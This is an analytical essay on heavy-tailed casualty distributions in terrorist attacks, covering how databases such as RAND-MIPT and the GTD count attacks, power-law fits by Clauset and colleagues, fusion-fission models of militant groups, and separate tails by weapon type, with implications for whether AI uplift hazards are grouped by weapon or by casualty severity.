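# Heavy-tailed casualties in terrorist and mass-casualty attacks, and what they imply for AI hazard categories

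## How attack casualties are counted and what a heavy tail is

Most terrorist attacks kill few people, and a very small number kill hundreds or thousands. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) covers 9,101 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and mid-2006. The average attack killed about four people. The worst, in New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749, roughly 7% of all the deaths in the data.

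This lopsidedness matters to anyone deciding which dangers from artificial intelligence deserve the strictest precautions. An AI system can increase a person's or group's ability to cause harm, an effect known as AI uplift. Developers and governments that want to guard against it could group the hazards by weapon type, such as firearms, explosives or biological agents, or by severity, meaning the number of people that one attack harms. The casualty record can partly answer which grouping is better, but what it shows about the largest attacks depends on how its compilers count casualties.

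### What counts as one attack

Most of the statistical work uses three databases, whose compilers disagree about what counts as terrorism and what counts as a single attack.

The American research institute RAND and the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism built RAND-MIPT, a database of attacks that starts in 1968. Each entry covers an attack on one target in one city on one day. The entries before 1998 are mainly international attacks, and later entries also include domestic ones. RAND's *Database Scope* lists the conditions an attack must meet to be included in the successor to this database, including a political objective and an intention to create fear. RAND's analysts also classify each attack by weapon, using a short list that ranges from knives and firearms to chemical, biological and radiological agents.

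The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) is larger and uses a looser definition of terrorism. The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the University of Maryland, maintains it, and it holds more than 200,000 records from 1970 onwards. The attacker must be a non-state actor who uses or threatens illegal force, and the goal may be political, economic, religious or social. According to START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021), a single incident must be continuous in both time and place. Four truck bombs that explode at nearly the same time in different parts of a city therefore count as four incidents, while an attack in which militants shoot the guards at a refinery's checkpoint and then blow up the refinery counts as one.

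The third database, ITERATE (International Terrorism: Attributes of Terrorist Events), covers only transnational attacks, in which the attackers, victims or location involve more than one country. Enders, Sandler and Gaibulloev (2010), in *Domestic Versus Transnational Terrorism*, removed doubtful cases from the GTD for 1970–2007, sorted the rest and found 12,862 transnational incidents, close to ITERATE's 12,784 for the same years, and 46,413 domestic ones. They class both the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway and the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing as domestic, so a study limited to transnational attacks omits the best-known chemical attack and a bombing that killed 168 people.

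The attacks of 11 September 2001 show how much the largest death toll in the data depends on the counting rule. RAND-MIPT has three events for that day, one each for New York, Washington and Shanksville, Pennsylvania. START's *Background Report* (2011) refers to four coordinated incidents, with 2,764 deaths at the World Trade Center, 189 at the Pentagon and 44 at Shanksville. When news sources give only a joint death toll for several linked attacks, START divides it among the records. *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) recombines such records, and so treats 9/11 as a single GTD event. That event has 2,763 deaths, so it is evidently the New York attack alone. Depending on the rule, the largest attack killed about 1,380 people (half the New York toll for each of the two aircraft), about 2,760 (New York) or 2,997 (the whole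 day).

The second-largest event also depends on the definition used. In the GTD it is the massacre of Tutsi refugees in Rwanda in April 1994, with 1,180 reported deaths. RAND-MIPT omits that massacre, and its second-largest event is the coordinated truck bombing at Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, with about 500 deaths. Clauset and Woodard attribute the difference to the GTD's broader definition, which includes some genocidal and criminal events.

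The GTD also has gaps. It has no usable data for 1993 because, as Enders and colleagues report, the box of records fell off a truck. START warns that shifts in data collection in 1998, 2008 and 2012 may explain part of any change in the number of attacks around those dates. Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database* points out that because the GTD relies on news reports, it is most likely to miss remote, failed and less deadly attacks. This is probably the least troubling gap for the study of large attacks, since the press seldom misses an attack that kills a hundred people, but it makes large attacks look like a bigger share of all attacks than they are.

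### Deaths or casualties

Casualties are deaths plus injuries, and ranking attacks by casualties gives a different order from ranking them by deaths. In the data that Clauset and colleagues used, the New York attack has the most deaths, but the largest event by casualties has 5,213, which fits the August 1998 car bombing in Nairobi. The largest injury count in the data is 5,000. If that count is also from Nairobi, the bomb killed 213 people, less than a tenth of the number killed in New York.

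A casualty threshold is the number of deaths or casualties at which a rule begins to apply. Anyone who sets one has to decide first whether to count only deaths or injuries as well. The Nairobi attack is well above a threshold of 1,000 casualties but far below one of 1,000 deaths.

Injuries are also harder to count. START left the number of people injured in New York on 9/11 blank until June 2017 because it had no valid estimate, then filled it in using information from the 9/11 Victim Compensation Fund. Death counts are more reliable, but they still depend on conventions. START includes attackers who die. When reliable reports conflict, its staff usually use the most recent figure. If that doesn't settle the matter, they use the figure most sources give, and failing that, the lowest. Rounding also affects the counts. Clauset and Woodard found unusually many GTD attacks with exactly 10, 20,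 100 or 200 deaths.

None of this invalidates the statistics. Order of magnitude matters most for a heavy-tailed record, so a toll of 190 instead of 200 changes little, though splitting or merging the largest events changes more.

### Richardson's law and the power law

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and physicist, counted deaths in violent conflicts well before anyone compiled terrorism databases. He placed conflicts on a logarithmic scale, from single homicides to the world wars, and reported in 1948 that their frequency falls as an inverse power of their size. For wars the power is about 2, as later researchers have also found. With that value, wars become a tenth as common each time the minimum death toll rises tenfold, and no particular size separates ordinary wars from exceptional ones. For example, wars that kill at least a million people are a tenth as common as wars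 that kill at least 100,000.

Richardson's wars have a heavy tail, meaning that events many times larger than the average are far more common than they would be under a bell curve or an exponential. City populations also have a heavy tail. The 600 largest cities in the United States had an average population of about 166,000 in 2000. Clauset and colleagues calculate that a bell curve fitted to those cities would predict a largest city of about 780,000 people, but New York had eight million.

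The power law is the simplest heavy-tailed distribution. In it, the frequency of severity x is proportional to x to the power of minus α. Written out as a probability density, it is

p(x) = ((α − 1) / x_min) × (x / x_min)^(−α), for x ≥ x_min.

The tail exponent α sets how fast frequency falls as severity rises, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. The tail start, x_min, is the severity above which researchers fit the power law. Small attacks often follow some other pattern, so a curve fitted to all attacks would fit the large ones badly. The fraction in front only makes the probabilities add up to one.

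Integrating this density from x upwards gives the exceedance probability, the chance that an attack is at least as severe as x:

P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^(1−α).

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, this is a straight line with slope 1 − α. But a straight line alone doesn't establish a power law, because a small sample from an exponential distribution can also look straight.

To estimate α from n attacks at or above x_min, Clauset and Woodard give the formula α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min), where x_i is the severity of attack i. For whole-number death counts, this is an approximation, and a good one once x_min reaches about 10. To choose x_min, they fit a curve for each candidate value, measure the widest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions, and keep the candidate with the smallest gap.

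Suppose α is 2.4 and x_min is 10 deaths, close to what these researchers find for terrorism. The exponent 1 − α is then −1.4. For 100 deaths, x / x_min is 10, and 10^(−1.4) is 0.04, so about 4% of the attacks that kill 10 or more people kill 100 or more. For 1,000 deaths, the ratio is 100, and 100^(−1.4) is 0.0016, or about 0.16%. Each tenfold increase in deaths divides the probability by about 25.

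These shares cover only attacks in the tail. In the RAND-MIPT data for 1968–2007, 994 of 13,274 deadly attacks, about 7.5%, killed at least 10 people. Multiplying 0.16% by 7.5% gives a chance of about 1 in 8,400 that a deadly attack kills 1,000 or more.

The table below gives the same calculation for other values of α. The last row shows an exponential tail that starts at the same value and has the same mean as the power law with α = 2.4.

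| Tail above 10 deaths | Mean deaths | 100 or more | 1,000 or more | 10,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 2.0 | infinite | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Power law, α = 2.4 | 35 | 4% | 0.16% | 0.006% |
| Power law, α = 3.5 | 17 | 0.3% | 0.001% | 0.000003% |
| Exponential | 35 | 2.7% | effectively zero | effectively zero |

At 100 deaths, the exponential and the power law with α = 2.4 give fairly similar probabilities. At 1,000 deaths, the exponential gives a probability of about 6 in a billion billion, so such an attack would effectively never happen.

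A small share of attacks causes a large share of the deaths. For a power law with α above 2, attacks of severity x or more account for a share (x / x_min)^(2−α) of all deaths in the tail. With α = 2.4 and x_min = 10, the 4% of attacks that kill 100 or more cause 40% of the deaths, and the 0.16% that kill 1,000 or more cause 16%. The dispute over how to count 9/11 affects how likely such an attack appears, because under the same power law an attack with at least half as many deaths is 2.6 times as likely.

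### When the average exists

The mean of a power law is finite only if α exceeds 2, and the variance, which measures how widely severities scatter around the mean, is finite only if α exceeds 3. The mean is the integral of severity times density. That product falls as x^(1−α), so the integral converges only if 1−α is below −1. The variance involves x² instead of x, which raises the threshold for α by one.

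The variance is infinite for any α up to 3, and the mean is also infinite when α is below 2. Clauset and Woodard's otherwise careful paper gives 2 as the limit for infinite variance. This is an easy mistake to make, because 2 is the correct limit for the exponent of the exceedance probability, which is α − 1.

Because α = 2.4 lies between 2 and 3, the tail has a finite mean but an infinite variance. The mean is x_min × (α − 1) / (α − 2), or 35 deaths, although half of the attacks in the tail kill about 16 people or fewer. Because the variance is infinite, a standard deviation computed from the record never settles on a value, however long the record gets, and it jumps whenever a new largest attack occurs. In the data that Clauset and colleagues used, the standard deviation is 31.6 deaths around a mean of 4.35, and a short calculation shows that the New York attack alone accounts for about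 83% of the variance.

### Other curves with heavy tails

A power law might describe large attacks, but so might a log-normal or a stretched exponential distribution. Under a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of severity follows a bell curve, which arises when many independent factors multiply together. Its density at severity x is proportional to x^(−1) × exp(−(ln x − μ)² / 2σ²), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln x before attacks below x_min are excluded. The stretched exponential has a density proportional to x^(β−1) × exp(−λx^β). When β equals 1, it is an ordinary exponential, and as β drops below 1, the tail gets heavier.

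Both curves eventually fall faster than any power law, and both have a finite mean and variance. Over a limited range they can look almost the same as a power law. Clauset and Woodard compared all three on terrorism deaths and found no clear statistical difference in how well they fit.

The choice of distribution matters most where there are no data. Suppose a stretched exponential with β = 0.2 also starts at 10 deaths, with λ set so that 4% of attacks kill 100 or more, matching the power law above. The share of attacks that kill 1,000 or more is then 0.024%, between six and seven times lower than under the power law. For 10,000 or more deaths, the share is about 860 times lower. Two researchers could therefore agree about how often attacks kill up to a few hundred people but disagree greatly about how often they kill 10,000 or more.

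Hydrologists, seismologists and insurers often model rare large events with a more general curve from extreme-value theory, the generalized Pareto distribution. If an event's severity is above a threshold u, the probability that it exceeds x is (1 + ξ(x − u) / s)^(−1/ξ), where s sets the scale and the shape parameter ξ sets the heaviness of the tail. If ξ is positive, the far tail behaves as a power law with α = 1 + 1/ξ, so a heavier tail has a larger ξ and a smaller α. An α of 2.4 corresponds to a ξ of about 0.71. The mean is finite if ξ is below 1, and the variance is finite if ξ is below 0.5. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential. If ξ is negative, the curve stops at a largest possible value, as it would if attacks of a given kind could not physically exceed some severity.

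Sorting AI hazards by weapon type amounts to giving each type its own casualty curve, perhaps with its own α and cap, and setting precautions for each separately. To sort them by casualty level instead, one would choose a threshold far out in the tail, such as 1,000 deaths, and apply the strictest precautions to any AI uplift that makes an attack above that threshold more likely, whatever the weapon.

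## The case that small and large attacks follow one distribution

Clauset and colleagues argue that attacks like 9/11 follow the same statistical pattern as the shootings and small bombings that fill most of the record. Large attacks are about as frequent as the pattern of smaller ones predicts, so they see no reason to explain the two separately. Analysts have often treated the largest attacks as outliers, different in kind from the rest, which Clauset and colleagues consider a statistical mistake, even if such attacks are unusual as operations. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2009) applies the same reasoning to wars. If one curve describes wars of every size, large wars may simply be "scaled up" versions of small ones.

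If small and large attacks follow one distribution, researchers can study severity without first sorting attacks by weapon, target or motive. It would also be a reason to sort AI hazards by casualty level rather than by weapon, since the weapon would be a detail of how the deaths came about.

### Fitting one curve to all attacks

Clauset and Young made the first version of this argument in *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism* (2005), where "scale invariance" is another name for power-law behaviour. They used the RAND-MIPT database's records of 7,088 attacks between 1968 and 2004 that killed or injured at least one person, and found a power-law exponent (α) of 2.21 for deaths and 2.17 for casualties.

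Two years later, they and the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch repeated the analysis on 10,878 attacks with casualties. Because casualty counts are whole numbers, they fitted a power law defined only on whole numbers. They chose where the tail starts using the smallest-gap method described above, and estimated the error in α by refitting the curve to random resamples of the attacks.

To test the fit, they simulated at least 1,000 sets of attacks from the fitted curve. The p-value is the share of these sets that strayed from the curve at least as far as the real attacks did. A low p-value would be a reason to reject the power law, but a high one would not prove that the power law is correct.

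| Severity counted as | Attacks | Attacks in the tail | Tail start | α | p-value (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 9,101 | 547 | 12 | 2.38 ± 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Injuries | 7,456 | 259 | 55 | 2.46 ± 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Casualties | 10,878 | 478 | 47 | 2.48 ± 0.07 | 0.99 |

The three exponents are close. The fit for deaths gives an expected count of about 0.3 attacks the size of the New York attack among the 547 in the tail, so a single one is not very surprising.

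However, "small" here means about a dozen deaths, because the fit for deaths leaves out the 94% of deadly attacks that killed fewer than 12 people. The data support the claim that attacks with a dozen deaths and attacks with thousands could lie on one curve, but not that all terrorist attacks do.

In both papers, the researchers also rejected the log-normal distribution as a description of the data. Clauset and Woodard's later comparison did not support that rejection. Small and large attacks could still follow one distribution, because a log-normal tail is also a single curve.

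### Stability over time

If attacks of all sizes come from one process, the curve should keep its shape from year to year. Clauset and colleagues refitted it to deaths in two-year windows, advancing one year at a time. They found that α stayed around 2 until 1997 and around 2.5 from 1998, with no trend within either period. The change coincides with the addition of many domestic attacks to the database, and the researchers suspect that their absence in earlier years had made large attacks look more common than they were.

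The frequency of severe attacks was also fairly steady. An attack in the tail occurred every 6.9 days on average from 1977 to 1997 and every 5.3 days from 1998 to 2006, a small difference compared with the variation between windows. The growth in recorded attacks came mostly from less severe ones. The average logarithm of the death toll, which reflects typical attacks more than extreme ones, barely changed over 38 years apart from an unexplained swing of roughly 13 years.

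The heavy tail therefore persists, but its exponent is less stable. With an α of 2, about 1% of the attacks in the tail are at least 100 times as severe as the tail's starting point. With an α of 2.5, only 0.1% are. Clauset and Young had found a much smaller change around 1998, from 1.92 to 2.00, using tails that started at one or two deaths, so the size of the shift depends on where the fitted tail starts. If the later estimate is right, adding a different sort of attack to the data made the most extreme events look ten times rarer, which fits poorly with a theory in which the sort of attack doesn't matter.

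### Where attacks happen

The exponent also differs between countries. Clauset and colleagues compared 1,244 attacks in the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of them rich, with 9,634 attacks elsewhere. The α for casualties was 2.02 in the OECD and 2.51 outside it. These values imply that, among attacks with at least 47 casualties, 4.4% in OECD countries and 1% elsewhere reach 1,000 casualties. Clauset and Young had found a wider gap, with an α of 1.71 for the G7, a group of large industrial economies, and 2.5 for the rest of the world.

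Attackers may have access to more destructive technology in industrial countries, or these countries may attract more ambitious attacks for political reasons. Clauset and colleagues think that politics must play some part, because eight countries, led by Turkey, account for 84% of the OECD attacks and 89% of the severe ones. Weapons could also explain some of the difference in severity. The largest OECD event is the 1995 Tokyo sarin attack, with 5,012 recorded casualties, which the researchers consider too high. The OECD attacks also include the one in New York.

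Other national traits explain very little about severity. In 2005, the political scientist Quan Li published a regression relating the number of transnational attacks in a country each year to traits such as its income, inequality, democratic participation, constraints on government and past attacks. Clauset and colleagues used the same traits to predict the number of deaths in each deadly attack. The largest prediction was below 10 deaths, although the deadliest attack in the data killed 2,749 people. When they instead predicted each country's total deaths per year, the largest prediction was below 16.

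The predictions are so low because this kind of regression estimates the average death toll for a given set of traits. The overall average is about four deaths, and almost none of the traits separate deadlier attacks from the rest, so every estimate stays close to that average. Comparing the predictions with 2,749 is a little unfair, because they are averages rather than maximums. But the regression also assumes that death tolls vary around the average according to a negative binomial distribution, whose tail eventually falls exponentially, and this would make an attack with thousands of deaths practically impossible.

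The conditions that affect how often a country suffers attacks thus seem to be poor guides to how deadly the attacks are, which supports studying severity separately. The regression has no variable for the weapon, however, so this result is not evidence that weapons are unimportant.

Some evidence suggests that differences in city size do not explain the heavy tail in death tolls. City populations have a heavy tail, so death tolls would have one too if attackers chose cities at random and killed a fixed share of the residents. But Clauset and colleagues found only a weak correlation of about 0.2, with an error just as large, between a city's population and the deaths in an attack there. In *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism*, Guo (2019) used more than 30,000 GTD attacks from 2002 to 2014 and reported power-law death tolls even within single cities, which differences in city size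 cannot explain. Guo's evidence is not very strong, since he treats death tolls as exponential later in the same paper.

### Planning against prevention

Clauset and colleagues propose a different cause, a contest between terrorists and states, which they present as a toy model. Planning an attack for longer can make it deadlier, but it also gives the police more time to find the plotters and the plotters more chances to fail or give up.

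Suppose that the potential severity of an attack grows exponentially with planning time t, so that x = x₀e^(gt), where g is the rate of growth. Suppose also that plots fail at a constant rate r, so that a share e^(−rt) of them survive to time t. If plotters aim for all planning times equally often, e^(−rt) is also the share of completed attacks that took at least that long to plan. An attack of severity x takes a planning time of t = ln(x / x₀) / g. Substituting this into the share gives

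P(X ≥ x) = e^(−rt) = (x / x₀)^(−r/g).

This is the exceedance probability of a power law with α = 1 + r/g. The two assumptions together produce a heavy tail, though neither includes one, because the exponential growth in severity offsets the exponential loss of plots.

If r equals g, α is 2. Clauset and colleagues suggest that states have a slight advantage because they outlast terrorist groups, which would put α a little above 2. Their estimate of 2.38 requires r to be 1.38 times g. At that ratio, about 38% of plots remain active after each doubling of the potential death toll.

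The published formula is α = 1 − κ/λ, where λ is negative. The paper defines κ as the growth in severity and λ as the loss of plots, but under those definitions faster growth in severity would make the tail thinner. The two rates seem to be swapped. The derivation above follows the clearer account in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009).

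The evidence for the model is anecdotal. Planning for 9/11 had apparently begun by 1996, while the bombers who tried to copy the London attacks of 7 July 2005 struck only two weeks after them, and none of their four main charges exploded. Nobody has measured the rates g or r, so the model can match almost any exponent. Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel (2018), in *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars*, object that the model makes every exponent of 2 or more equally likely, whereas observed values cluster around 2.5. Clauset and colleagues regard the flexibility as necessary, because the exponents they measured differ by weapon and by country.

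The OECD result is a harder test of the model. An α of 2.02 means that about half of the plots that reach a given severity also reach twice that severity, compared with about 35% outside the OECD. Rich countries probably have more capable police, which should raise r and make the tail thinner. To fit the OECD result, the model therefore needs severity to grow much faster with planning in rich countries than elsewhere. Their airliners and crowded buildings could have that effect, but this is a guess.

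Clauset and colleagues assume that severity grows only up to some finite limit, and they suggest that the choice of weapon may set that limit. The weapon could also change g, since an extra month of work on a truck bomb may add a different number of potential deaths than an extra month on a pathogen.

### Groups that merge and break up

Johnson, Spagat and colleagues, in *Universal patterns underlying ongoing wars and terrorism* (2006), trace the exponent to how fighters organise. They adapted their model from one in which stock-market traders form herds. In the model, an insurgent force consists of many small groups that sometimes join together or scatter, for example when the army is searching for them. At each step, the model selects a group at random, with larger groups more likely to be selected. That group either breaks up completely, with a small probability ν, or merges with another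 group.

Clauset and Wiegel generalised the model and showed where the exponent comes from. Let n_k be the number of groups with k members, and let groups of sizes i and j merge at a rate proportional to (i × j)^a. If a = 1, this rate is proportional to the number of possible links between a person in one group and a person in the other. Once the group sizes settle into a steady state, groups of each size above one must form as fast as they disappear:

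½ Σ (i^a n_i)(j^a n_j) = k^a n_k × Σ j^a n_j.

The left side counts the mergers that create a group of size k, summing over all pairs of sizes that add up to k. The right side counts the mergers that absorb a group of size k, summing over all group sizes. The full equation also has a term for groups that break up, which is negligible in a large pool of N people because it grows in proportion to N while the merger terms grow as N². Breakups still matter to the process because they supply the individuals who form new groups.

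To solve all these equations at once, Clauset and Wiegel combine the unknown numbers into a single function, f(z) = Σ k^a n_k z^k. Multiplying the balance equation by z^k and adding up over all k from 2 gives a quadratic equation:

½ f(z)² = f(1) × (f(z) − n₁z).

Its solution is f(z) = 2n₁(1 − √(1 − z)). In the power series for f(z), the coefficient of z^k falls as k^(−3/2) for large k. That coefficient is k^a n_k by definition, so n_k falls as k^(−a−3/2). With a = 1, the exponent for group sizes is 5/2.

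For example, a pool of 10,000 people would contain about 5,000 people on their own, 625 pairs, 208 groups of three, and only about two groups of 100 or more.

To get from group sizes to casualties, the researchers assume that every group is equally likely to attack in a given period and that casualties are proportional to the group's size. Death tolls then have the same exponent as group sizes, 2.5, which is close to Clauset and Wiegel's figure of 2.4 ± 0.2 for terrorism worldwide.

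How groups break up does not affect the exponent. Clauset and Wiegel conclude that a state that only breaks up cells may not change the severity of attacks in the long run, and that making it harder for cells to join forces could do more. This seems too pessimistic about breaking up cells, because more frequent break-ups would remove the largest attacks even without changing the exponent. In the original model by Johnson and colleagues, the power law ends in an exponential cutoff that depends on how often groups break up. By their formula, the cutoff is near 40,000 units of size if one step in 100 is a break-up, and near 360 if one step in ten is.

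Changing how groups merge changes the exponent α. In *Simple fusion-fission quantifies Israel-Palestine violence and suggests multi-adversary solution*, Huo, Manrique and colleagues (2024) consider fighters who can link up only with others nearby. Two groups then make contact only along their edges, which gives a = ½ and α = 2. For Gaza, they report that α fell from 2.6 to 2.0 after 7 October 2023, and they attribute the fall to fighters losing long-range communications. But bombing also became much heavier in the same months, which could lower α even if fighters grouped together as before.

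The weakest assumption is that casualties are proportional to group size. A handful of people killed 168 in Oklahoma City with one truck bomb. Johnson and colleagues anticipate this problem by giving each group an "attack strength", defined as the average number of people killed or injured in an event that involves the group. Attack strength accounts for weapons, explosives and information as well as people, so a lone suicide bomber who knows when a canteen will be full can have a high one.

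That answers the objection but raises another. The derivation requires strengths to add up when groups merge and to divide into single units when they scatter. This is reasonable for people with rifles but much less so for a nerve agent, which two groups don't create by merging and which doesn't become many small weapons when they scatter.

### Testing the merging model

There is some direct evidence that fighters merge and scatter. Huo and colleagues cite records of the Provisional Irish Republican Army that show clusters of members, linked by past operations, friendship or family, forming and dissolving. They also cite similar behaviour among online supporters of Islamic State. Clauset and Wiegel note that contact between cells is risky for an organisation, and that nobody knows whether mergers are frequent enough to produce the predicted pattern.

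Most tests have been indirect, comparing exponents. Johnson and colleagues found that α had moved towards 2.5 in the wars in Iraq and Colombia and was near 2.5 in Afghanistan, and noted that terrorism outside the G7 has the same value. Terrorism inside the G7 does not fit, with an α of 1.71. This exception is serious for anyone interested in extreme attacks because G7 terrorism includes 9/11 and the Tokyo sarin attack. Clauset and colleagues thought their own exponents varied too much for one universal value.

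Spagat and colleagues carried out the broadest test, with 273 armed conflicts from 1989 to 2016 and 60 terrorist organisations. Among the conflicts, the median exponent α was 2.5, and 95% of the values were between 1.6 and 4.0. They then used the range of exponents in a random third of the conflicts to predict a range, in the other conflicts, for the ratio of events that reach a given death toll to events that reach 1.5 or 2 times that toll. Over 1,000 repetitions, the predictions worked best for the steps from 10 to 20 deaths and from 20 to 40, with median success rates above 80%. They worked less well for the largest events, where data are sparse. Power-law predictions also did better than log-normal ones.

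They warn that if small and large events follow one curve, countries where a conflict has produced only small events so far should prepare for much larger ones. In 50 of the conflicts, no event had killed more than 20 people, and 17 of these conflicts were still active in 2016.

The warning is sensible, but even though estimates of α cluster around 2.5, they vary enough to make a large difference for extreme events. About 6% of events that kill at least 10 people would kill at least 1,000 if α were 1.6, compared with one in a million if it were 4.0. Some of the variation probably comes from small samples, because the study includes conflicts with as few as 30 events. Huo and colleagues cite an even wider range of estimates, from 1.37 to 5.21, for conflicts and terrorism around the world, and they conclude that violence in the Israel-Palestine region is a special case that fits their narrower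 prediction.

In the most recent test, *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026), Abdou and Johnson divided the fighting in the two countries between 2023 and 2025 into nine periods and estimated α for each. By this time the theory allowed large groups to be more or less robust than small ones, which widened the predicted range to between 1.5 and 3.5. Almost all the estimates fell between 2.5 and 3.5. The lowest were 2.48 in Yemen from April to July 2025 and 2.59 in Syria from March to July 2025, both periods of major battles. Abdou and Johnson cautiously suggest that larger groups of fighters mattered more in these periods.

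Abdou and Johnson assume a power law because their theory predicts it, and they don't test it against other curves. Their approximate p-values fall below 0.05 in eight of the nine periods, which by the usual standard means rejecting the power law in those eight. They attribute the low values to small and imperfect datasets.

Part of the trouble seems to be that the formula treats deaths as continuous, which is a poor approximation when the tail starts at one or two deaths, as it does in four of the five Yemen periods. In the last of these, α appears to jump to 3.5, as if the fighters had scattered again. But a whole-number power law with the same average logarithm of deaths would have an α of about 2.2. The same correction lowers the April–July value to about 2.1, so the jump nearly disappears.

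Several of the largest events also have little to do with the size of a group of fighters. They include an Israeli air strike in Syria that killed about 105 people, air strikes on Yemen's Ras Isa terminal that killed about 80, and an explosion at a petrol station. Abdou and Johnson acknowledge that changes in weapons, targets or reporting could also alter the tail. The study is therefore only weak evidence that group dynamics set the exponent.

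### What each cause implies about weapons

Suppose that group dynamics set the exponent, and that each weapon simply multiplies the casualties a group of a given size can cause. If the choice of weapon doesn't depend on group size, α stays at 2.5 for every weapon and for all weapons combined. If attackers lost access to one weapon and switched to another, the frequency of attacks would still fall with severity at the same rate.

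The weapon would still affect the risk. With an α of 2.5, a weapon that harms ten times as many people per attacker makes attacks above any high threshold about 32 times (10^1.5) as common. Even under the theory in which weapons matter least, attacks with some weapons would exceed a casualty threshold far more often than attacks with others.

Clauset and Young favoured an explanation in which weapons matter more. They found that attacks with different weapons follow different power laws, and described the total as a mixture of them. Mixing alone cannot explain a heavy tail, because if the casualty distribution for every weapon had a thin tail, the total would follow a power law only if the weights in the mixture did too. But if some of the distributions are already heavy-tailed, the one with the heaviest tail largely determines how often the largest attacks occur, however rare the weapon.

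Suppose 10,000 attacks each kill at least 10 people. A common weapon with an α of 2.5 accounts for 95% of them, and a rare weapon with an α of 1.8 accounts for the rest.

| Deaths | Attacks with the common weapon | Attacks with the rare weapon | Rare weapon's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
| 100 or more | 300 | 79 | 21% |
| 1,000 or more | 9.5 | 12.6 | 57% |
| 10,000 or more | 0.3 | 2.0 | 87% |

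Between 10 and 1,000 deaths, the combined attacks look much like a single power law with an α of about 2.3. The difference would be hard to detect in a real record, because only about one of 547 attacks, the number in the 2007 tail for deaths, would be expected to kill 1,000 people or more. A single power law can therefore fit the pooled data well even if most attacks in the far tail use one weapon.

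In this example, eliminating the rare weapon would prevent 5% of the attacks but 87% of those that kill at least 10,000 people. The benefit would be smaller if the attackers switched to another weapon, as Clauset and colleagues expect them to do when a weapon becomes hard to get. It would be smaller still if the substitute had an equally heavy tail.

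## The case that each weapon type has its own tail

Clauset and colleagues sorted their 10,878 attacks with casualties into six groups by weapon and fitted a power law to each group. Chemical and biological attacks make up only 0.2% of the total but have by far the heaviest tail, which makes them close to the rare weapon in the earlier example.

| Weapon | Attacks | Mean casualties | Largest attack | Tail start | Attacks in the tail | α |
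|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 274 | 5,012 | 1 | 19 | 1.5 ± 0.2 |
| Fire | 133 | 17 | 1,200 | 2 | 85 | 1.9 ± 0.1 |
| Other or unknown | 1,000 | 9 | 5,010 | 5 | 189 | 2.17 ± 0.09 |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 4 | 1,058 | 5 | 744 | 2.37 ± 0.05 |
| Explosives | 4,869 | 19 | 5,213 | 49 | 412 | 2.52 ± 0.07 |
| Knives | 254 | 2 | 107 | 3 | 52 | 2.6 ± 0.2 |

The "other" group includes unconventional weapons, and the researchers put 9/11 there. The largest attack in the group, with 5,010 casualties, must be the New York attack that day.

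With an α of 1.5, about one in three attacks that reach a given number of casualties also reach ten times that number. For bombings above 49 casualties, about one in 33 do. In the planning model described earlier, where α = 1 + r/g, an α of 1.5 would mean that the potential severity of chemical plots grows at twice the rate at which the plots fail. The potential severity of bomb plots would grow at about two-thirds of their failure rate.

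Multiplying the number of attacks in each tail by the exceedance probability gives the number of attacks to expect over the 38 years of data.

| Casualties | Chemical or biological | Explosives | All other weapons | Chemical or biological share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 1.9 | 139 | 21 | 1% |
| 1,000 or more | 0.6 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 10% |
| 10,000 or more | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 47% |

If the curves hold beyond the data, stopping every chemical and biological attack would prevent only 0.2% of the attacks that harm anyone, but nearly half of those that harm at least 10,000 people. This is a strong argument for treating weapon types separately, and it would apply to AI uplift as much as to other sources of capability. However, no attack in the data reached 10,000 casualties, and the chemical and biological curve is based on only 19 attacks.

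### The bend in the curve for bombs

Bombings follow a power law only above 49 casualties. Below that level their curve is flatter, because bombs harm a moderate number of people more often than other weapons do. Bombings are so common that they cause a similar bend in the curve for all weapons combined.

Suicide attacks are an obvious possible cause. Clauset and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Pape, who found that suicide attacks between 1980 and 2001 killed 13 people on average, while other attacks killed one. In their own data, suicide bombings caused 41 casualties on average, compared with 14 for other bombings. The 692 suicide bombings were about 14% of all bombings but caused nearly a third of the casualties from bombings.

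When the researchers removed the suicide bombings, the bend remained, but the power law fit the upper tail better. The p-value rose from 0.60 to 0.82, while α hardly changed, at 2.55. Suicide bombings therefore seem to follow a different pattern from other bombings. Separating the attacks by target, tactic or region reduced the bend but did not eliminate it.

Changes over time explain more of the bend. In each of the first three decades of data, the power law for bombings began between 2 and 20 casualties. In the decade from 1998, which contains 73% of the non-suicide bombings, it began at 49. Part of this shift may have occurred because the data included more domestic attacks after 1998, but the bend was already growing before then. The researchers suggest that terrorists' bombs had improved, but they did not test this.

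The bend makes it harder to compare bombs with chemical weapons. Of the 4,869 bombings, 412 (8.5%) caused at least 49 casualties. A single power law starting at one casualty would produce that share with an α of about 1.6, close to the 1.5 for chemical and biological weapons.

Nearly all the chemical and biological data also lie in this lower range. A mean of 274 casualties over 19 attacks gives a total of about 5,208, and the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway accounts for 5,012 of these. The other 18 attacks harmed about 196 people in total, so none can have harmed more than 179. Their average of 11 casualties is lower than the average for bombings.

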